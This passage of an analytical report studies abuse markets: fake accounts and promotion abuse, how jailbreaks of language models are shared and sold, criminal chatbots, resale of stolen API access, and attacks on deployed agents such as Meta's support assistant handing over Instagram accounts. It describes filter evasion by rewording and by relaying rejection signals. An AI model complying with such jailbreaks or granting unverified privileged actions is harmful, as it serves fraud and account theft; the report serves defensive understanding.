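Large operators can pay less than the list price by using one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives an example using older prices for Google accounts. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card bought in bulk cost between 14 and 42 cents, but 58 per cent of the abusive accounts in the data shared a phone number with at least four others. At five accounts per card, even the most expensive card cost only 8.4 cents per account. A business that estimates an attacker's costs from the price of single codes will therefore overestimate them.

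Disposable phone numbers let people receive messages without their own phone. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that messages sent to such numbers to create fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

Another option is to pay real people to sign up. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who acquired 2,290 YouTube accounts this way for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Different people created these accounts, but most methods for detecting fake accounts look for signs that one person created them all.

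### Organisers and their recruits

Chinese speakers call people who hunt for bonuses and pricing errors the "wool party". The name comes from a 1999 comedy sketch in which a shepherdess is accused of taking her collective farm's wool to knit her husband a sweater. Tan writes that early members registered a few extra accounts in the names of relatives and friends, and became more organised in the early 2010s, when online lending platforms began to pay sign-up bonuses. By 2019, members were using several burner phones and false IDs, and gathered in chat groups where a "head fleecer" shared promotional links and gave help for a fee.

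Casual members just claim a deal that looks too good to be true. Organised members register accounts in bulk with false or stolen identity details, as a Tencent researcher explains in the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese tech companies fear the "Wool-Pulling Party"*. Other people supply them with phone numbers or write software that grabs coupons faster than a person can.

Two Chinese industry reports from the period suggest how many people were involved. A 2017 report co-written by the finance arm of the retailer JD counted over 1.6 million people in the whole business, including suppliers. A 2018 report co-published by Tencent put the number who exploit technical flaws to get coupons at more than 1.5 million. Because the definitions differ, the figures support each other less than they seem to.

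Tan reports that many businesses tip off head fleecers about coming promotions because the extra sign-ups make their user numbers look better. Starbucks, by contrast, ended a bonus for new app users in December 2018 after it saw large numbers of registrations from burner phones.

More recent evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 315 cases of promotion abuse that Meituan's user service team reported in the second half of 2024. The cases involved 5,373 people, an average of 17 per case. Meituan estimates that such abuse costs it about $10 million a year.

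The researchers found two schemes, which often overlapped. In one, an organiser wanted more cut-price oil, milk or beer than Meituan allowed each account to buy, so they recruited other customers to place orders, paid them in cash or gifts, and resold the goods. In the other, local dealers who earned cashback on sales got friends, relatives and strangers to make repeated purchases. In the most serious cases, dealers shared their networks, and the purchases came from hundreds or thousands of accounts.

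In the past month, 82 per cent of the people involved had also made purchases unconnected with any promotion. Li and colleagues conclude that most were ordinary customers who occasionally joined in, and that some did not know the platform's rules. The sample may exaggerate the share of ordinary customers, because the reports came mainly from delivery drivers and dealers, who would probably notice crates of milk arriving at one address but not fake accounts that collect only digital coupons. Even so, the study shows that organisers can borrow their neighbours' accounts instead of buying accounts.

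### Why many participants do not feel like thieves

According to Frank on Fraud, most of the people in the videos of the Chase queues seemed to think they had found free money and did not realise they were about to commit fraud. Calling it a "glitch" encouraged that belief by putting the blame on the bank's machines. Bank of Ireland had a similar rush in August 2023, when an error let customers withdraw or transfer money they did not have. The bank warned them that they would owe whatever they took.

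Others know that the company did not intend the payment but think it acceptable to take the money. *TikTok Users Encourage Check Fraud* (Pitt, 2024) describes participants who said they badly needed the money and were only using a loophole at a large institution. PaymentsJournal's *After TikTok's Glitch Craze, Banks Look to Prevent the Next Fraud Fad* reports that 42 per cent of Generation Z consumers admitted in late 2023 to falsely disputing a genuine purchase, and that they saw it as a victimless crime against firms that could afford it. The figure may be so high because of how the survey question was worded, but the excuse resembles that of Chase's customers.

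Companies encourage this view when they let people keep what they took. In November 2018, China Eastern Airlines mistakenly sold first-class and business-class tickets at a 97 per cent discount, then honoured them and got good publicity. Pinduoduo's error came two months later, in the weeks before Chinese New Year, when shopping apps normally hand out large numbers of coupons. A customer who saw a free 100-yuan voucher might well have taken it for a real offer. The public argued afterwards over how much blame the users deserved, since most of them had hacked nothing (Fu, 2019, *Behind Being Harmed by Hacking, the Developing Risk Management of Pinduoduo*).

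These attitudes greatly enlarge the pool of possible participants. Suppose a post about an error reaches a million people. If one in a thousand will commit what they regard as fraud, the company faces 1,000 claims, but if one in twenty will take what looks like a lucky discount, it faces 50,000. Videos of strangers succeeding probably raise the share further, because each new participant makes the act look more normal and less risky.

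The pool can also shrink once people learn what they have done. After CNBC reported in October 2024 that Chase was pursuing the customers who had taken the most, some people voluntarily returned the money.

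## How are jailbreaks shared and sold?

People share jailbreaks freely. Most jailbreaks only produce forbidden material, such as malware or sexual images of celebrities, and don't make money directly.

People gain from jailbreaks in four ways. Some post them for free and earn a reputation. Some charge for the text of a jailbreak, or for a subscription to a service that uses it. Some sell criminal chatbots, many of which are another company's model under a new name. Others resell stolen access to paid models, sometimes with a jailbreak included.

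### Free sharing on Reddit and Discord

The most detailed record of free sharing is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers December 2022 to December 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, the texts that people give a model, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts (9.3 per cent) as jailbreaks.

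The study identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels. A prompt counted as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one or if it appeared somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost every time. The labels were therefore reliable, but a prompt could count as a jailbreak without ever having worked.

The study reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar texts rather than groups of people. The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by how much editing it would take to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. When users copied a jailbreak and altered it slightly, the copies ended up in the same group.

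About 91 per cent of the groups held fewer than nine jailbreaks. In these small groups, an average of two accounts shared the jailbreaks over 42 days. In the 11 larger groups, an average of 24 accounts shared them over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread the jailbreaks that work, but their tests give this only weak support. Jailbreaks from the large groups succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 64 per cent for those from the small groups.

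Most sharers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79 per cent did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, and the busiest, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. The data don't show why these people posted, but some websites gave them visible credit. Jailbreak Chat let visitors vote on whether each prompt worked, and FlowGPT counted how often people used each one. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that malicious projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular harmless projects.

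Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, however, the websites supplied about three-quarters of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. One group of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In comments the researchers read, users asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only public sites would have learned of the Discord group months late. The 23-day average leaves out any jailbreak that never reached a website, so it understates how long people can keep one private.

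### How long a public jailbreak lasts

Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the large groups on three versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. The average success rate was 68.5 per cent on the March 2023 version, 67.1 per cent on the June version and 10.3 per cent on the November version. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the way the jailbreaks failed is still informative.

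The November version answered 41.6 per cent of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, so adding one made it much less likely to answer. When the researchers attached one of the failed jailbreaks to a harmless sum, the model refused that too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. If so, it was reacting to the familiar text of the jailbreak rather than to the user's question. Lightly rewording the published text got past it, raising the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7 per cent to as much as 85.7 per cent.

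The popularity of jailbreak prompts changes quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat to simulate which prompts people were likely to try each day, and found that one prompt after another rose to dominate. The simulation assumes that newcomers pick popular or trending prompts, and nobody observed which prompts they used.

Developers still patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, expected published prompts to work poorly, so for its own tests it took only the underlying ideas and rewrote them in new words. The text of a public jailbreak may therefore fail soon after it becomes famous, while the idea can keep working in other forms. The paper does not measure how many days either lasts against a current model.

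### What it costs to find a new one

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them to make jailbreaks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of these areas. The results are from July 2026.

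| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Researchers estimate that the cost of breaking a leading model varies more than a hundredfold between companies. A newer version isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological-weapons jailbreaks that experts had found for Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

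The $58 search used the researchers' own toolkit, so a beginner would need more time or money. The zeros don't prove that Claude and GPT are secure, because the team left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies. A jailbreak can also be useful to a criminal without being universal.

Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Other criminals had begun to test and share the jailbreak method, according to Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*. Free copies of the method could take some of Trim's customers, and wider use makes it more likely that Anthropic, which makes Claude, will notice the method and patch it.

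### From selling prompts to selling subscriptions

The offers that Lin and colleagues found in 2023 included CodeGPT and MakerGPT, two products that relied on jailbreak prompts and cost 10 forum tokens each. Prompts may have been so cheap partly because a seller who hands over the text of a jailbreak can't stop the buyer from giving it away.

A subscription gives the seller more control because the customer doesn't see the jailbreak. The customer types a request on the seller's website, which adds the jailbreak, sends both to the model, and returns only the answer. Shen and colleagues saw this change begin in 2023, when users started packaging a jailbreak with a model as a service and promoting it in online communities. Hidden jailbreaks can sometimes be recovered, however. Lin and colleagues used prompt injection to reconstruct 52 jailbreaks that the owners of publicly available projects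 had concealed.

Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) describes a recent example, Kriminal.ai, which resells jailbroken access to Grok. The service advertises five price levels, takes payment in cryptocurrency and can be found through Google. By FAR.AI's figures, Grok is also the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak, which would make it an obvious choice for a seller who has to replace a jailbreak after every patch.

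### Criminal chatbots

Sellers advertise some subscriptions, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, as AI systems made for crime. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 25 advertisements from 11 sellers for 14 services. The sellers said the services could write malware, phishing emails or scam websites.

The researchers obtained nine of the services and tried to identify the model each one used. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT used an "uncensored" model, one that produces anything a user asks for.

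Monthly subscriptions cost from about $65 to $199. Lin and colleagues say that services using jailbreaks were often cheaper than those using specially trained models, but their price list includes many exceptions. XXXGPT used jailbreak prompts and cost $90 a month, while Evil-GPT, which they classed as uncensored, cost $10.

The best evidence of income concerns WormGPT. The researchers traced two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some of the customers who paid may have received nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access, and other WormGPT customers reported the same problem. WormGPT's seller later announced that the service was closing, blaming media pressure.

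Services that depend on another company's model can also stop working without warning. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the old models they used. Companies retire old models routinely, whether or not anyone is abusing them.

Sellers can avoid that risk by running a model that anyone can download. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum in August. The seller claims the model is proprietary, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, a free model from Alibaba. The price is $35 to $75 a month in the advertisement but $22 to $47.14 on the service's own website. No outside company can patch Luciferus, so the seller can promise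 that it will last longer than a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude. The cheapest version supplied code when Sophos asked it for malware, but the researchers did not run the code to see whether it worked.

Other buyers get much less than they paid for. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service, as reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The service ran an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. Its answers drew on publicly available cybersecurity articles, and the advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Such services sell for $60 to $700, so 200 customers would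 bring in $12,000 even at the lowest price. The seller would need little more than a set of instructions and enough money to run a free model.

These sellers also compete with people who give the same thing away. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 forum listings about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run such a model without a commercial service.

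Demand seems limited too. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied AI use in a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. It found that criminals mostly used ordinary commercial AI products, and concluded that other researchers had overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack. Newcomers wanted company and identity from a forum as much as knowledge. The study also found that AI was changing fraud and the running of fake accounts more than technical hacking, so weak demand for hacking chatbots does not mean that fraudsters will ignore AI.

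### Stolen access to paid models

A business that uses a paid model usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to determine whom to bill. Anyone who gets the key can run the model at the business's expense.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme worked. A user typed a request into a simple program, which sent it to a relay server. The request then went, with a stolen key attached, to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft runs for its customers. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped the group behind the scheme work out how to get round the filter. Users made thousands of harmful images this way.

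Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and often offered several levels of service and payment; and users. The company named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Three of the seven unnamed users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, so they may only have wanted free or cheap access.

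Neither document gives the group's prices or income. The complaint says the stolen services were worth more than $5,000, but it gives that figure to meet a legal threshold, and the real amount could be far higher. One email to Microsoft's lawyers alleged that a single relay had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions. That allegation is weak evidence, because several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

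A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the operation cut off the group's revenue. The wider trade continued. Techzine reports that a marketplace called silver.inc sells access at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price, while the victims pay the full rate. The seller can profit at almost any price because it pays nothing for the model itself.

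Competition may push prices lower still. Google's threat researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at up to 97 per cent off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Because AI companies look for abuse and close accounts, some sellers promise a free replacement login if the first stops working.

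Some of this access comes from promotional offers rather than stolen keys. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that sellers also collect sign-up bonuses and credits meant for start-ups, then resell them by the account, by the request or by the amount of text processed. This kind of promotion abuse is unusually easy to turn into cash, since the seller can pass the free credit straight to a paying customer.

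Not all buyers are criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes unofficial services that attract researchers and students who can't afford the official price or who live where the developer doesn't offer its model. Some of these services misrepresent which model they supply, so a customer may pay for a leading model and get a cheaper one. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* predicts that the incentive to steal access will grow as models become more powerful and expensive to run. Okta sells protection against such theft, but its reasoning is plausible. The same incentive leads some people to use shops' support chatbots as free general-purpose assistants.

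### Why forbidden text is hard to price

Advertised prices vary enormously, even between products that do much the same thing.

| What the buyer gets | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT or MakerGPT (2023) | 10 forum tokens | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT (2023) | €109 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| BLACKHATGPT (2023) | $199 a month | Lin and colleagues |
| Luciferus, forum price (2026) | $35 to $75 a month | Markovic |
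| "Hacker AI" services (2026) | $60 to $700 | Kommersant |
| Hijacked model access on silver.inc | 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price | Techzine |
| Cheapest model access found by Google (2026) | 97 per cent below the normal price | IT之家 |

Stolen access is the easiest of these to value, because the developer publishes a price and the thief offers a discount on it. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text has no list price to compare against, and its value depends on whether the buyer wants amusement or hopes to write malware, which could earn a lot or nothing. The buyer may also be unable to judge the result. A beginner can easily mistake a confident summary of public articles for expert help.

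Cheap alternatives also limit the price of jailbreaks. Someone who can rent Luciferus for $22, or follow a forum post to run an uncensored model at home, has little reason to pay $100 for a jailbreak unless it unlocks a much more capable model. Companies also pay for jailbreaks through contests and bug bounties, but they do so to fix weaknesses.

A jailbreak that triggers a refund is much easier to value, because each success produces a known amount of money. The most that a buyer should pay is roughly

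value = n × (p × c − k),

where n is the number of attempts the buyer can make before a patch, p is the chance that each attempt works, c is the cash from each success and k is the cost of each attempt.

Suppose a jailbreak makes a shop's agent grant $40 of store credit, which sells for $28. If half the attempts work and each needs a $2 account, the average profit is $12 per attempt, so a buyer who expects to make ten attempts should pay at most $120 for the jailbreak. If the shop is likely to patch the weakness after two attempts, the jailbreak is worth only $24. The buyer can also tell straight away whether it works by checking whether the credit arrives.

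There is no market price to compare with the $120, because the services Lin and colleagues catalogued offered malware, phishing emails and scam websites rather than refunds. But this example shows how much a jailbreak's price depends on the tools the model controls. If the shop's agent could only answer questions, the same jailbreak might produce only an embarrassing screenshot.

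## What has happened to deployed AI agents so far?

In the spring of 2026, thieves used Instagram's AI support assistant to take over thousands of accounts and offered the most desirable usernames for sale. Of the publicly reported attacks on deployed agents, this one has the best evidence of a market behind it. In most of the others, programmers got free coding help from a company's chatbot, or a single customer got a chatbot to offer a bargain.

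### How the Instagram thefts happened

Meta, which owns Instagram, had long offered little human help to people who lost access to their accounts. It introduced the support assistant in March to deal with this, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. On the product page, Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta says its agents increased the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30 per cent in 2025, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*.

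Account recovery is hard to automate because the person asking has often lost the usual proof of ownership, such as the password or access to an old mailbox. Other evidence is needed, and Meta seems to have used location as part of it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes a December 2025 blog post about the tool, in which Meta said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations.

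Hackers took over Instagram accounts by disguising their location to match the owner's and getting Meta's AI assistant to send a recovery code to an email address they controlled. They could then set a new password and lock the owner out. Hackers released a video of one such conversation on Telegram, and TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in it had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*.

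Most of the dates come from an entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) and from Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). The best account of the days after Meta announced a fix is The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
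|---|---|---|
| March | Meta announces the assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts | 404 Media |
| 17 April | The breach begins | Maine Attorney General |
| 31 May | Word of the method spreads through several Telegram channels | Krebs on Security |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the abuse, disables the tool and cancels outstanding reset links | Meta |
| 1 June | Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announces that the company has resolved the issue | Engadget |
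| 2 June | More users report losing accounts, and Telegram users claim the exploit still works | The Next Web |
| 5 June | Meta notifies state authorities | Meta |
| 19 June | Meta formally notifies affected users | Maine Attorney General |

### How long it lasted and how many accounts it reached

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) called the abuse "months-long" but gave its start as 17 April, 44 days before 31 May. Isaac and Tan's article says hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption in it says March. The flaw may have existed since the March launch, but the earliest theft in the official record dates from April.

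Sources also disagree about the end date. Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) dates an emergency patch to Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the abuse. Meta's date is probably right, because the company gave it to regulators and Krebs on Security relayed a report of a patch over the weekend. But Meta has a reason to prefer a later date, since it makes the company's response look faster.

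If Meta's dates are correct, the response delay, R, was less than a day, and almost all the abuse happened before the company noticed. Nobody has published a daily count of thefts, so it is impossible to tell whether a few people used the exploit steadily for six weeks or many people did most of the damage once the videos spread.

The often-quoted total of 20,225 accounts is a maximum, although Whittaker wrote that "at least" that many people had lost control of theirs. Meta counted an account if somebody had reset its password through the tool, the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. The company acknowledged that the real owners may have made some of those logins. The total includes 37 users in Nebraska and 30 in Maine.

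### Two-factor authentication and the first fix

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attack bypassed it entirely. Meta wrote that thieves could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video agreed. Their admission is persuasive because hackers usually gain from exaggerating what an exploit can do.

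The confusion may have arisen because a thief could still reset the password of an account with two-factor authentication, even though the second check then stopped them from logging in. This may also explain why the internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a higher total than the official notice. According to those documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers breached 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication may have kept hackers out of the other 14,000, although the reporters don't explain the difference.

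It is less clear whether the first fix worked. On Monday 1 June, the day Stone announced it, people in the Telegram channels said the exploit had stopped working, according to *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* (Koebler, 2026). On Tuesday, others in the channels claimed that it still worked, and more users reported losing their accounts. These reports don't prove that the fix failed, because owners may take a day or more to notice a theft, and thieves can keep selling usernames they stole before the fix.

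But Stone's "resolved" probably meant that Meta had switched the tool off, not repaired it. In its letter of 5 June, Meta said it would correct the email check before relaunching the tool. According to the internal documents, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their passwords, and to leave every other route to its support products open. If one of those routes had the same fault, thefts could have continued, but there is no public evidence that they did.

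### Persuasion or a missing check

Experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection. Meta blamed the faulty email check, and Stone said the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The conversation in the hackers' video fits Meta's explanation better. The attacker made a short, polite request of the kind the assistant was meant to handle, and didn't try to override its rules or wear it down. An honest user who had lost access to their email might have written almost the same thing.

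Nobody outside Meta has published an examination of the code, and the company has a commercial reason to defend its AI. In early June it introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use to book appointments and complete transactions. But Meta gave its explanation to state attorneys general, and making a false statement to them would be risky.

Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That criticism holds even if Meta is right about the bug, because a conversation could trigger a password reset without a working check of the user's identity.

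The cause also helps explain why the method spread, since strangers on Telegram could copy it successfully without having to argue well.

### What the thieves sold

Instagram's early users claimed short usernames that collectors now want, including common forenames and the names of countries. Thieves had stolen and resold these "OG" names for years, but they used to need more skill or help. They might trick the owner with a fake message, break into the owner's email, or bribe a phone company's employee to transfer the owner's number to another SIM card. The assistant gave thieves a much easier way to supply an existing market. Its buyers include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, according to Isaac and Tan.

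The Decoder reported that stolen usernames changed hands within minutes and that some such names can sell for six-figure sums. The hackers estimated that their haul would bring more than half a million dollars, but there is no public list of completed sales. The internal documents are better evidence of a commercial motive. They record that thieves took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames, which a vandal who only wanted to post a message would have no need to do. If all of these were among the 20,000 breached accounts, that is more than one in six.

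The thieves sold usernames, but nobody has reported a sale of the method. By the time outsiders learned about it, people were sharing videos and screenshots for free.

Other hijackers wanted attention. Somebody used a senior Space Force official's account to post pro-Iranian messages about the war in Iran. Meta confirms that hackers got into the Obama White House account but disputes that they did so through the assistant. The cosmetics chain Sephora and the home-security company SimpliSafe also lost control of accounts.

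Getting help was much easier for some victims than for others. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she recovered her account in five to ten minutes. Others told 404 Media that they could find no way to reach a human. Ordinary users had to deal with the same automated assistant that hackers had used against them.

Neither the victims' losses nor Meta's costs are public. Reuters reported that the incident sent Meta's shares down more than 5 per cent, but investors were already worried about the company's spending on AI, so the fall is a poor measure of the damage.

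### Free work from support chatbots

CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (April 2026) collected examples of people using support chatbots as free general-purpose assistants, along with estimates of what this costs.

The estimates are in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually measure and charge for use. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a simple programming task uses more than 2,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as the 200 to 300 used by an ordinary question about an order. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, estimated that if 5 to 8 per cent of a chatbot's traffic was off-topic or unusually complex, that traffic could account for a quarter or more of total spending.

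These two estimates fit together. If free riders account for a fraction f of conversations and each of theirs uses m times as many tokens as an ordinary one, then

free riders' share of the bill = f × m ÷ (f × m + 1 − f).

If 5 per cent of conversations use ten times the tokens, the share is 34 per cent. At seven times the tokens, which is closer to the ratio of 2,000 to 300, it is 27 per cent. But both men gave expert opinions rather than measurements, and the formula assumes that every token costs the same.

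People who use a shop's chatbot for free programming help may account for a large share of its bill but still cost the shop little. Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, an ordinary one uses 250 tokens, and the shop pays $10 per million tokens. If 500 of the conversations are programming tasks of 2,500 tokens each, those tasks use 1.25 million tokens and cost the shop $12.50 a day, or about $4,600 a year. The true cost would be higher, because the model also processes its instructions and the earlier conversation each time it replies.

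Some experts doubt that this is a serious problem. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told CIO that most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother with a shop's chatbot when they could use a free ChatGPT account. Kale replied that free accounts soon reach their limits on complex questions, while business chatbots often run better models and set no limit.

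St-Maurice is probably right about a person with one question. The costs are more serious if somebody connects a chatbot to software that sends requests automatically. If 500 people a day each used a million tokens this way, the imaginary shop would pay $5,000 a day. An attacker might also run up the bill on purpose, which security engineers call a "denial of wallet" attack.

Social media users showed Amazon's customer-service chatbot writing code and giving a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO's reporters reproduced the trick.

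### The Chipotle chatbot

The evidence for the most famous example is weaker. In March 2026, people began sharing posts that appeared to show Pepper, the support chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, solving programming problems. One widely shared LinkedIn post was by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket. By 24 March, Chipotle had stopped the chatbot from holding irrelevant conversations, according to CX Foundation (2026).

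In April, however, a Chipotle spokeswoman told CIO that somebody had made the viral image in Photoshop, and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. She didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use or how the company knew the image was fake.

Two developers then made Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, usable outside the company's website. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, Maksim Soltan worked out how the website communicated with Pepper and built a way for other software to use it. Rob Dezendorf connected this to OpenCode, a free programming assistant, and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Users could then get coding help inside an ordinary programming tool while Chipotle supplied the model.

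Dezendorf's project page also invited other developers to do the same with chatbots from more companies, including Lowe's, Home Depot and Expedia. In *ChipotlAI-Max*, Downes (2026) added Nordstrom and IKEA to the list of possible targets. It isn't clear whether any of these attempts succeeded.

Chipotle changed its system in response, which closed off the access, according to Gizmodo. By then 824 people had given the project a star on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and dozens had copied it to adapt. The project later reached 1,230 stars, according to SourcePulse's *chipotlai-max*. A star is closer to a "like" than to a download, so the star counts don't measure how many people used Chipotle's computing.

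Chipotle's statement that Pepper could not code is hard to reconcile with Soltan and Dezendorf's software. Chipotle may have been right about the one image but wrong about the chatbot, or its spokeswoman may have been describing Pepper as it was after the March change. Neither Gizmodo nor CIO describes an independent test of Pepper, so the Amazon case is better evidence that free riding works.

Nobody seems to have charged for access to Pepper. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke, and he hoped Chipotle might propose a marketing collaboration. He thought the project was popular because programmers want more AI than they can afford. Claude Code, a leading commercial programming assistant, starts at $20 a month and costs much more with heavy use.

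By contrast, the trade in stolen access to AI companies' own models is well established. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the payments company Stripe estimated token thieves account for one in six new customer sign-ups. Stripe's Patrick Collison said free trials were becoming too expensive for AI start-ups to offer.

The existing trade in stolen access to leading models makes a restaurant's chatbot less attractive to a reseller. A customer who can buy that access at a steep discount has little reason to pay for a support chatbot that may stop working the next day. Free riding could still grow as a hobby, since hobbyists don't need the access to have resale value.

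### Customers who got a bargain

In December 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. The chatbot only generated text agreeing to the sale, and the dealer never handed over the car, although Reuters describes the chatbot as having been tricked into "selling" it. The screenshots made the dealer look foolish, and people have cited them since as a warning about chatbots. The incident is poor evidence of criminal demand because the exploit produced nothing that anyone could resell.

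An unverified Reddit post from February 2026 describes something closer to a real loss. According to the post, a customer spent about an hour talking to a British shop's chatbot, got it to offer an 80 per cent discount, and placed an order for about £8,000. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer would have paid £1,600 and the shop would have given up £6,400 in revenue.

The story is plausible, since in tests persistent customers can persuade models to break a policy, but nobody has confirmed that the shop, the customer or the order existed. Even if it is true, it describes only one person and one shop. An hour of improvised conversation is also harder to sell than a short set of instructions.

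A third case may not have involved an exploit. In *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Hughes (2026) reported in June that a car dealer had withdrawn its chatbot's offer to buy back a customer's vehicle because the dealer thought the offer too generous. Hughes considered it reasonable. A customer who simply accepts a chatbot's offer has deceived nobody, whether or not the law requires the business to honour it.

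### Finds sold to the companies themselves

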